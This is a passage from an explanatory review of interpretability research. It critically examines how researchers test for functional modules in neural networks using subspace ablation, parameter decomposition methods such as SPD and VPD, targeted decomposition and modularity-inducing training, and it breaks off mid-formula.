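For comparison, Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for color. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its signal, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A network may therefore not depend on a direction that carries a lot of information, just as it may not depend on a selective neuron.

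### Networks without specialized neurons

The main test used a set of tasks that neuroscientists introduced in 2019 to study how one recurrent network handles many jobs. They had found that how the networks were organized depended heavily on the function each neuron applies to its summed input. With softplus, whose output is always positive, networks usually developed clusters of neurons that were active in related tasks, and silencing a cluster mainly harmed those tasks. Most networks with tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, had no such clear clusters. The neuroscientists suggested that methods that analyze the whole population's activity might suit those networks better. Their negative result concerned clusters of neurons, so the tanh networks might still have been modular in some other way.

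Saha and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 11 of the tasks. Their two unrelated tasks were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. To measure a neuron's preference for one task, they compared how much its activation varied in each:

preference = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B).

They counted a neuron as specialized if this value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task was more than three times its variance in the other. By this standard, 74% of neurons were specialized in the softplus network, compared with 30% in the tanh network. The table shows the double dissociation index for each way of dividing the network.

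| Division | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by preference | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned reordering of neurons | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, lesions to neurons are almost as selective as lesions to subspaces. In the tanh network, none of the tested divisions of the neurons separates the tasks well, but a rotation does. This is good evidence that a network can have functional modules that don't align with its neurons.

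Some improvement down the table is expected, because each kind of map includes the previous one and Saha and colleagues started the search for a linear map from the best rotation. The size of the jump from reordering to rotation is therefore more informative than the rise itself. In the softplus network, the score fell slightly from rotation to linear map, from 0.73 to 0.70, which shows that the search can miss the best map, since the linear map could have been any rotation. Saha and colleagues also saved the version of each map that scored highest on a rough measure of selective damage. The scores in the table come from new trials, but, as with the masks in *Break It Down*, they describe the most separable division the search found.

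The result confirms a suggestion by Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks under 48 combinations of design choices and recorded how much each neuron's activation varied in each stage of each task. Stages with similar requirements, such as remembering a direction, involved similar patterns of neurons. Tanh networks showed the same relationships among stages, although their individual neurons took part in many more stages. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks also contain clusters, but that these are "not aligned to unit axes". Their evidence was correlational, and they reported lesioning only a softplus network, so the removal experiments on tanh networks add a causal test.

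Driscoll and colleagues also explain why positive activations favor specialized neurons. Two computations interfere least if their patterns of activity are at right angles, which means that multiplying the patterns neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. If activations can be negative, the products can cancel, as they do for (1, 1) and (1, −1). If no activation is negative, no product is negative, so the sum is zero only when no neuron is active in both patterns. Their networks also had a penalty on total activity, which pushes activations toward zero in neurons that aren't needed. Softplus never outputs exactly zero, so the argument is only approximate for these networks.

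### Tasks that share a computation

Two tasks can fail to separate even in a network with clear modules. Saha and colleagues repeated the search with two overlapping pairs of tasks. Both tasks in each pair require the network to make a comparison. In the first pair, one task inserts a delay between the two stimuli being compared, and in the second, one task adds stimuli that the network has to ignore. Even with the most favorable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in the softplus network or 0.002 in the tanh network.

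The networks could still have modules despite these values. If one part compares stimuli and another stores them, removing the first harms both tasks, while removing the second harms only the task with the delay. This is a single dissociation, which leaves the index at or near zero. The index measures whether two whole tasks depend on different parts of the network, but the modules may correspond to smaller computations that several tasks use.

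Driscoll and colleagues found such shared computations, which they call dynamical motifs. In a recurrent network, activity changes over time even when the input stays constant, and a motif is a recurring pattern of such change. For example, to remember a direction, the network's activity settles at one of many resting points arranged in a ring, each standing for a different direction. Several tasks used the same ring. The researchers checked this by gradually changing the task instruction from one task to another and tracking the resting points, which moved smoothly instead of disappearing and reappearing elsewhere.

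They also silenced clusters of neurons in a softplus network. Removing one cluster harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. It disrupted the network's resting points when the network had to respond, but hardly moved them while it took in the stimulus. The damage was therefore mostly limited to one stage of processing, which is stronger evidence about the cluster's function than a drop in overall accuracy would be.

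This is a clear case of reuse, which Csordás and colleagues rarely saw. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared their motifs, which suggests that spare room alone doesn't lead a network to duplicate a computation. All the tasks used the same inputs for stimuli and the same outputs for answers, so no extra routing was necessary. This fits the view of Csordás and colleagues that shared inputs and outputs encourage reuse.

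### Content, style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in pretrained models. For images, they redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, giving 640,000 training images. They tested the maps on 10,000 images made from 100 new photographs and 100 new styles, so every test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For language, they paired sentences with paraphrases, which keep the meaning, and with generated sentences that keep the grammatical template but change the subject.

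They evaluated these maps by retrieval. For each test image, they found the 99 nearest images in the style subspace and counted how many had the same style, then did the same in the content subspace. The style ratio is the first average count divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 means the two subspaces find same-style images equally well. The content ratio works the same way. For language, they measured how accurately each subspace finds a sentence with the same template. The syntax score is the syntax subspace's accuracy minus the meaning subspace's, divided by the syntax subspace's accuracy. A score of 0 means the two are equally accurate, and 1 means the meaning subspace never finds such a sentence. The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

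| Map | Swin-Base: style ratio | Swin-Base: content ratio | GPT-2 XL: syntax score | GPT-2 XL: meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| General linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most other image models followed the same pattern, but the ResNets did not. Even with a general linear map, ResNet-50 had ratios of only about 1.17. Its content and style may be entangled in a way that no linear map can undo, or the search may have missed a suitable map.

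Saha and colleagues removed subspaces only from the recurrent networks. In the image and language models, they measured which properties each subspace represents but did not test what the model could no longer do without it, so these results are not causal evidence. Their abstract nevertheless includes the claim that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate under subspace ablation. In the discussion, they acknowledge that they have yet to run such behavioral tests, such as removing the content subspace and checking whether the model loses object recognition but can still judge texture.

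The missing test matters because their regression experiment found directions that carried information but had almost no effect on behavior. In their comparisons with brain scans, the style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace better predicted activity in higher ones. This shows that the subspaces contain different information, but not that the models use them for different jobs.

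The language subspaces may also not represent what their names suggest. Paraphrases often share many words, as Saha and colleagues note, so the "meaning" subspace may partly track vocabulary. Sentences built from one template share few words overall, but the published examples repeat small words such as "through", "their" and "when" in the same places. A subspace that tracked those words could be used to match sentences from the same template without representing grammar more generally. A harder test would use templates with different small words and paraphrases with no words in common.

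### What the search could produce by itself

A rotation of a 256-dimensional space has 32,640 adjustable parameters, and a general linear map has 65,536. With this many parameters, the map might create the separation it is supposed to find, as a weight mask might. Saha and colleagues report several controls for this.

In the motion and color networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26 in this set of tests. Each was compared with 100 random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts but in different directions, and the random maps had an average index of 0.0009. This is a weak control, because a small random subspace will seldom contain much of either signal. A better control was to repeat the whole search after shuffling the correct answers, which gave an index of only 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base likewise brought both ratios down to about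 1.

They also tried to separate two properties that can't be independent. Using images of handwritten digits in 100 styles, they searched for one subspace encoding an image's exact content and another encoding the digit's category. Since the exact content determines the category, a subspace that contains all the information about content must also contain the category. As expected, the search failed, and the content subspace was better at finding digits of the same category than the subspace meant for category. The same procedure did separate content from style on these images.

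Together, the controls make it unlikely that the method would separate whatever two labels a researcher chose. But none of them uses an untrained network, so they don't establish that training created the separation. Random filters can preserve differences in color and texture, so a linear map might partly separate style from content even before training. Running the search on the same architecture with random weights would show how much of the ratio of 16 depends on training.

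Alternatively, the subspaces may contain separate signals that feed a shared computation. In the motion and color task, the two kinds of evidence enter through separate inputs, and a single mechanism might accumulate whichever is relevant. Removing the motion signal before it reaches this mechanism would harm only motion decisions, and likewise for color. The index would then be high even though both decisions use the same mechanism. Performance on both tasks fell when everything else was removed, which fits this account but could also come from general disruption.

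The same worry is weaker for the two unrelated tasks. Each task has its own instruction input, so a subspace might carry only the instruction. But if removing an instruction were enough to produce a high index, the pairs of overlapping tasks should have had high indices too, and they didn't.

General linear maps can also distort the activations severely. In some image experiments the condition number reached about 10,000. Removing a block under such a map can change the neurons' activations greatly, and the network may then fail because its activations are abnormal. Saha and colleagues found separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so extreme distortion is unlikely to explain the image results. A rotation does not stretch activations unevenly, so the index of 0.37 in the tanh network is in one respect more convincing than the 0.47.

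### More functions than dimensions

In a layer with *D* neurons, at most *D* functions can each have their own coordinate, and fewer if each function needs several dimensions. For example, a layer of 256 neurons has room for 17 functions that need 15 dimensions each. A layer can store more features than this through superposition, but then no linear map can give every feature its own block of coordinates.

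A test that considers two functions at a time can miss this limit. Take the earlier case of two neurons that store three features in directions 120 degrees apart, and call the features *a*, *b* and *c*. The three directions add up to zero, so increasing *c* has the same effect as decreasing *a* and *b* equally. A linear map can turn the activations into

*z*₁ = *a* − *c* and *z*₂ = *b* − *c*.

When *c* is absent, *z*₁ depends only on *a* and *z*₂ only on *b*. Removing either coordinate then destroys one feature and leaves the other intact, which is a perfect double dissociation. But *c* uses both coordinates, so either removal damages it. By symmetry, the other two pairs of features can also pass the test, each with its own map, even though two dimensions can't hold three independent modules.

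Some selective removal is still possible in this case. If one removes the direction of *a* and keeps the direction perpendicular to it, *b* and *c*, when active separately, produce signals in opposite directions along what remains. Each has 75% of its former strength when read along its original direction. But if *b* and *c* occur together with equal strength, they cancel and both are lost. The damage to other functions therefore depends on how often they are active together, and testing one function at a time would underestimate it.

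Saha and colleagues leave the extension to more than two functions open. In the network with 11 tasks, a useful next step would be to remove each subspace and measure accuracy on all 11 tasks. For a large language model, the researcher would also have to decide which functions to include. Methods for splitting the weights into components are meant to avoid this choice. With 100 functions, there are 4,950 pairs, and even if every pair passed the test, the functions might not have separate subspaces.

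## Decomposing the weights without naming a function first

Weight masks and searches for subspaces both start with a function that the researcher has chosen, so they can't find one that nobody thought to look for. A mask also can't separate two mechanisms that share a weight. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and the weight matrix

*W* = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]].

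The first matrix in the sum is twice the projection onto the direction (1, 1)/√2, and the second is the projection onto (1, −1)/√2. The first mechanism therefore responds only to the sum of the inputs, and the second only to their difference. The input (1, 1) produces (2, 2), all of it from the first matrix, while (1, −1) produces (1, −1), all of it from the second.

Each of the four weights contains a contribution from both mechanisms. None of the 16 possible masks, each of which keeps or deletes individual weights, isolates either mechanism. A mask has to delete all four weights to stop the layer from responding to (1, 1), because the weights are all positive and can't cancel. It also has to delete all four to stop the layer from responding to (1, −1), because the two weights in each row have different sizes.

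Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, so several components can contribute to the same weight. It learns the components from the network's behavior on ordinary data. To remove a component, one subtracts its values from the weights.

### What the components must satisfy

The simplest kind of component is a rank-one matrix, *UV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are lists of numbers. It multiplies each incoming activation by the matching entry of *V*, adds up the results, and outputs *U* scaled by the sum. *V* is therefore the direction it reads from and *U* the direction it writes to. In the example, the first component reads from and writes to (1, 1), and the second reads from (0.5, −0.5) and writes to (1, −1).

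The same matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many other ways. One of them has a component for each input neuron:

*W* = [[1.5, 0], [0.5, 0]] + [[0, 0.5], [0, 1.5]].

With this division, the input (1, 1) needs both components, whereas it needed only one before. The first division uses fewer components per input if the layer usually receives multiples of (1, 1) or of (1, −1), and the second uses fewer if the input neurons are usually active one at a time. The choice of components therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

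*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for the components into which it decomposes a network's weights. The components must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly, must also leave the output unchanged.

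The last requirement rules out components that have nothing to do with how the network works. For example, adding an arbitrary matrix *E* and its opposite −*E* to the list of components would leave their sum unchanged. Removing both would do no harm, so both would look unneeded. But removing only one would change the weights by *E* and probably ruin the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every training input has its own invented component that produces the right output for that input alone. One more component makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition is a lookup table, yet it needs only one component per input. It fails the stricter test because leaving in some of the other inputs' components would disrupt the output.

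A matrix can have more of these components than it has rows or columns, so the method can also separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

### From attributions to adversarial removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights contributes to the output. It then runs the network again with only the *k* components that contribute most, and adjusts those components so that the second output matches the first.

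In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) identified three problems with APD. Each component is as large as the whole network, so 100 components take 100 times the memory. The researcher has to choose *k* without knowing how many mechanisms the network needs for an input. Gradients often give a poor estimate of what would happen if a component were removed.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains about 2.4 million numbers, but each subcomponent can be specified with only 3,840. Instead of using gradients to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*, SPD trains a small network to predict it on each input. A value of 1 means the output depends on keeping the subcomponent, and 0 means that removing any fraction of it should make no difference.

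To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, then *m* is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If *g* is 0, *m* can take any value from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions together so that the network's output stays the same whatever the random numbers are. Fractions in a weight mask could rewrite the function, but here they are a disturbance that the output has to withstand.

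Predicting *g* = 1 for everything would satisfy this test, so SPD adds a penalty on the sum of |*g*|^*p* over all subcomponents, where *p* is a positive constant. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network its developers tried it on, including two that were too difficult for APD.

Random removal can miss serious faults. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each affect some output, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01. With all 100 in place, the effects cancel. Random values of *r* typically leave an error of about 0.03, but removing only the negative ones leaves an error of 0.5.

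Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore adds an optimizer that searches for the most damaging values of *r*. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this addition, the worst removals could make a decomposed language model's output worse than random. VPD's training error has five terms:

error = 0.5 × (output change under the worst removals found)
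+ 0.5 × (output change under random removals)
+ 0.0002 × (importance penalty)
+ 0.0001 × (frequency penalty)
+ 10⁷ × (mean squared difference between the weights and the sum of subcomponents).

VPD measures the change in output by the KL divergence, which is how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. It also treats any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as an extra component that must always be removable. This prevents VPD from leaving important computation outside the decomposition.

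The frequency penalty discourages a single rank-one matrix from serving two unrelated purposes. For a subcomponent that is important at *s* positions in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to *s* × log₂(1 + *s*). Suppose a subcomponent does one job at four positions and another job at four other positions. It contributes 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, as a single piece, and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, if split in two. The importance penalty is the same in both cases, so only the frequency penalty favors the split.

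An unlimited search for damaging removals would be too strict. In the example with 100 subcomponents, the small effects may be noise from superposition that normally cancels out, so we may not want to count all 100 as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition by requiring the search to use the same removals for every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in a single text. They don't have a general answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

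### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed the six weight matrices in each layer, 24 in total, but not the matrices that convert words to activations and back. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these, about 2%, at each position in a text.

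The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on subcomponents alone. The last column gives the fraction of the original training that the full model needed to predict equally well.

| What the model runs on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removal of unneeded subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
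| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The errors are close together, but late training improves a model slowly, so a small increase in error can represent a lot of lost learning. The 205 subcomponents reproduce much of the model's basic competence but miss many of its refinements. The search for damaging removals still succeeds if it runs long enough. The KL divergence is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320.

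The main alternative is a transcoder, which replaces a feed-forward block and imitates its output using a few active units from a large collection. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders in the usual way, to match each block's activations, VPD gave better predictions for a given number of active pieces. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the best ones gave better predictions than VPD. At one setting, transcoders increased the prediction error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

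However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on each block's original input, and their added error rose to about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received the output of earlier transcoders instead. VPD's added error stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, which improves predictions without showing how the original blocks work. This result is a better argument for VPD than the first comparison.

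When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count, whereas the number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in line with the number available, because broad units split into narrower ones. The stable count is some evidence that VPD's subcomponents reflect the network rather than how many are available, although it doesn't show that each run finds the same ones.

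### Attention that crosses heads

In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the layer attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Attention heads divide each of these matrices into blocks, but most of VPD's subcomponents extend over all the heads in a layer.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent positions. Each is important at more than 96% of positions, and their interaction is strongest over short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent positions fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. Because the mechanism spans several heads, a study that removed one head at a time would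 have disabled only part of it each time.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which is important at punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, often over longer distances. The query subcomponent therefore contributes to two behaviors, and naming it after either one would be misleading. A query-key pair is a better candidate for a unit with one function, although it only directs attention, and other subcomponents carry the information.

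Another query subcomponent shows why importance is more useful than activation. It responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the output only after words like "it" or "there". Two key subcomponents detect those words. Unless one of them is active, the query has nothing to match, so "she is" can activate the query subcomponent strongly without making it important. Its activations alone would suggest that it detects linking verbs in general.

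### Small circuits that are incomplete

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions through the whole model. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her" when they removed the rest, both randomly and adversarially, and found a set of 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent in the set influenced the others.

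Two pathways contributed most. In one, the first layer detects "princess" and attention in the last layer carries a signal for femaleness to the position of "lost". Removing a single subcomponent of that attention layer changes the full model's top prediction to "his". In the other, the third layer detects the verb and makes object pronouns more likely.

Repeating the search without random or adversarial removal left only six subcomponents, nearly all from the same two pathways. The six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's 0.586. But under the most damaging removals of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150. The six can produce the answer when everything else is removed, but they can't suppress pathways that favor other answers when parts of those pathways remain.

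Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem affects much of the research that uses masks to find subnetworks. Their evidence supports this, since the six subcomponents passed a sufficiency test and even outperformed the full model, as the masked speech model did. The count of 150 parts depends on how intensive the search for damaging removals is and on how strongly the method penalizes size, so we can't conclude that the true circuit has 150 parts.

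A second example gives evidence against small circuits without relying on adversarial removal. After an opening angle bracket and the symbols "u, v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Removing the relevant second-layer attention outputs from the full model reduces this to 0.015. But when the model runs only on the subcomponents selected for this prediction, removing the same outputs leaves the probability at about 1, so the prediction depends on those outputs in the full model but not in the reduced one.

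In the bracket example, removing either of two feed-forward subcomponents lowers the probability of the correct closing bracket to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favors other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. Because it still predicts a closing symbol, the two subcomponents mainly help determine which kind of bracket to use.

### Editing one subcomponent

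If a subcomponent reads one signal and writes another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a third-layer subcomponent that is important at the "eyes" of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiling face. They wanted to edit it so that the model would follow these eyes with the letter "o", making a surprised face. Colons have many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context.

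They kept the subcomponent's reading direction *V* and replaced its writing direction *U* with

−*α* × *u*ₒ/|*u*ₒ|,

where *u*ₒ is the direction that makes the model predict "o" and *α* sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is necessary because this subcomponent's reading is negative at emoticons, so the two negatives make "o" more likely. The edit worked without any further training.

They compared the manual edit's side effects with those of LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, describes the side effects as similarly low in its *Paper Summary* but acknowledges that fine-tuning still performs better.

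The result is good evidence that the subcomponent affects emoticon predictions in the expected way. It is weaker evidence that the model has one emoticon module, because at least five other subcomponents in the same matrix also respond to emoticon eyes. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so most behaviors may be harder to edit.

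### Decomposing only what some inputs use

Fully decomposing a network takes a lot of computation, and most of the components may be irrelevant to a particular question. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of a network that process a chosen set of inputs, in their ICML workshop paper *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*.

Parameter decomposition works poorly when run only on the target inputs, because they use only some of the possible directions in the activations. The method can give the components arbitrary effects in the other directions, so removing a component may damage the model's output on unrelated text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on both the target inputs and ordinary text. Each matrix also has a catch-all component that contains everything outside the learned subcomponents. On target inputs, the catch-all has to be removable,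 so the subcomponents must carry out the computation without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays in place, but the method still penalizes the use of subcomponents to limit their interference with other tasks.

They applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting code in CSS, the language used to style web pages. The decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but did much worse on every other language tested, where the divergence was 2 or more.

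This submodel is close to sufficient for CSS, but it isn't a separate CSS module. Many of its subcomponents are also used on other text, so removing all 1,638 would damage much more than performance on CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that were often important in CSS and rarely elsewhere. One was important for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing individual subcomponents like this harmed performance on CSS while leaving other languages almost unchanged.

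A narrower experiment comes closer to a double dissociation. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and a 12-layer model had memorized both endings. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents for the two phrases. Removing some affected only the numpy ending, removing others affected only the pandas ending, and the rest mattered for both. Removing the phrase-specific subcomponents could erase the endings with almost no effect on other text. When they left out the second data stream and the catch-all, all the subcomponents had large side effects.

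They also swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in attention and one in a feed-forward block, and rescaled them to the right strength. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The method was not trained to make such swaps possible, and they tried only these two pairs, so the result is stronger evidence of function than removal alone. However, two short memorized phrases are an easy case.

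Unlike full decomposition, targeted decomposition requires the researcher to choose inputs, though not to name a function. A poor choice can hide part of a mechanism. If a model has redundant mechanisms for the same task, the method may also keep only some of them and put the others in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that this may be a bigger problem for their method than for full decomposition.

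### From subcomponents to functions

VPD finds subcomponents without using any description of what they do, so researchers have to work out their functions afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label 10,000 subcomponents in about eight words each. For each subcomponent, they gave Gemini up to 30 passages where it was important, along with statistics on the words at those positions and the words the decomposed model predicted next.

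In a test of whether VPD's subcomponents are interpretable, a language model received several passages that activate a subcomponent and one intruder that doesn't, and had to identify the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. When importance values below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

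This tests whether the passages have something in common, but not whether the label describes it correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues found several faulty labels. The labels for two query subcomponents omitted that these subcomponents respond mostly near the start of a text, and another label omitted a role in predicting object pronouns. Some subcomponents may not have a single role. One in the femaleness pathway is important for female names but also in a range of other contexts, including scientific text.

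A better test would use the label to predict where a subcomponent matters in new text and how removing it changes the output. Someone who knew only the label "closes angle brackets" should be able to predict that removing the subcomponent makes other brackets more likely. The emoticon edit and the numpy exchange are tests of this kind, but they cover only a few subcomponents.

Most single subcomponents are too small to be modules. Each belongs to one matrix, but even directing attention to the previous word requires both a query matrix and a key matrix. VPD also determines importance separately at each position, so finding that a subcomponent is needed at many positions doesn't establish that it does the same job at all of them.

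Groups of subcomponents are better candidates. Bushnaq and colleagues group them by minimizing

cost = sum over groups of *s* × (log₂ *k* + *α* × *n*),

where *s* is the number of positions at which any member of the group is important, *k* is the number of groups, *n* is the number of subcomponents in the group and *α* is a constant. Merging two subcomponents saves the cost of listing them separately, but both then count as used whenever either one is needed. If two subcomponents are equally common and a fraction *c* of the positions that need one also need the other, merging them pays off when

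*α* < (*c*/(1 − *c*)) × (log₂ *k*)/2.

With 10,000 groups, such pairs merge when *c* is above about 43% if *α* is 5, and above about 75% if *α* is 20. The boundaries between groups therefore depend on the researcher's choice of *α*, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analysis. One group that looked sensible contained three subcomponents from two attention layers, all important at opening angle brackets.

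Components needed at the same time may have different functions, as when two unrelated mechanisms are both needed at the start of every line. Components can also work together at different positions, as do the key that detects "it" and the query that detects "is". A method that compares importance only at the same position will tend to put these in separate groups. To call a group a module, researchers would still need to remove it, test several functions and look for a double dissociation.

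The approach also assumes that networks use only some of their mechanisms on each input, and it favors decompositions that fit this assumption, so finding that few subcomponents are needed is partly a result of the method. The reconstruction error provides a check, since a network that used all its mechanisms on every input should be hard to reproduce from a few subcomponents. Decomposing a copy of the model with shuffled weights would show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

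Scale is the most obvious practical limit. The largest of these models, which had memorized the numpy and pandas endings, is about the size of GPT-2's smallest version. The published dimensions of the network that predicts causal importance imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose. The maps of influence between subcomponents are also incomplete explanations, because they summarize complicated interactions as single numbers and can't be used to compute the model's output.

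Runs of VPD with different random seeds also find different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run and measured the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.61 to 0.81. Vigouroux and Sharkey report stronger agreement between two runs on the numpy and pandas phrases.

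Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good ways to divide the same weights. If so, differences between runs wouldn't make any one decomposition wrong, but a subcomponent from a single run would be a poor candidate for *the* module that performs a function. Researchers could still check whether interventions have the same effects across runs, for example by removing each run's emoticon subcomponents and comparing which predictions change.

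## Networks trained or built to be modular

Researchers can also build separation into a network, or encourage it by penalizing connections during training, and then test whether the parts take on separate functions. This lets them vary the amount of separation and compare networks that differ in little else.

### Two groups joined by a few connections

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman ran an early version of their two-digit experiment with 100 neurons in each group instead of 25. They measured specialization in three ways. First, they trained a mask for each digit that kept 5% of the weights, and counted how many of those weights lay in each group. Second, they froze a group and retrained only its output connections to identify one of the digits. Third, they checked how similar a group's activations were on pairs of inputs that shared one digit.

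Each method gives a group one score for its own digit and one for the other digit, which they combined as

specialization = (own − other) / (own + other).

For example, if 90% of the mask for a group's own digit and 30% of the mask for the other digit lie inside the group, its specialization is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

A group's activations preserve so much of the original image that retrained output connections can identify the digit even when the group's internal weights are random. Béna and Goodman therefore connected each group to its output through a layer of five neurons, which can carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

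The retraining and correlation measures of specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. At that point, fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups remained (100 in each direction). The mask measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4.

Specialization is unsurprising when there are only a few connections, since they can't carry much information about the other digit. With more connections, training doesn't limit the information exchanged to the one bit that the task requires.

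In the later study, Béna and Goodman varied the task and the network to find out when specialization appears. The groups didn't specialize when the two digits were usually the same, because recognizing one digit was usually enough to identify the other. They specialized more when they received letters from two separate sets than when they received digits.

Scarce resources also encouraged specialization. If each group received only its own image, the number of connections between the groups mattered most. If both groups received both images, the number of neurons mattered most, and the groups specialized when neither was large enough to recognize both digits on its own.

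This result is consistent with the double-addition experiments. In both cases, a network with spare capacity learned the same thing twice. In the addition experiments, the duplication gave each sum its own adder, which counts as specialization, whereas here it lets both groups recognize both digits, which counts as a lack of it.

The measures can also miss a division of labor. In some of the networks, each group produced an answer, and the more confident answer became the output. Often one group came to determine the output while the other supplied it with information. The first group needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized even though the two groups had different roles.

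Specialization changed while a network processed a single pair of digits. With steady images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate, then stayed level. With new noise in the images at every step, it kept falling, presumably because the groups gained more information as they continued to communicate. When the digits appeared at random times, both groups began to represent whichever digit appeared first. Béna and Goodman tracked these changes with a trained decoder, not by ablation. Still, a label based on testing a group at one moment could be wrong a few steps later.

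### Noise that favors separate pathways

Béna and Goodman chose the boundary between the groups in advance. Designers of larger networks rarely know how a task divides, so learning the boundary during training would be more useful.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. They added noise to every hidden neuron during training, with variance

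*σ*² × |*h*|^*α*,

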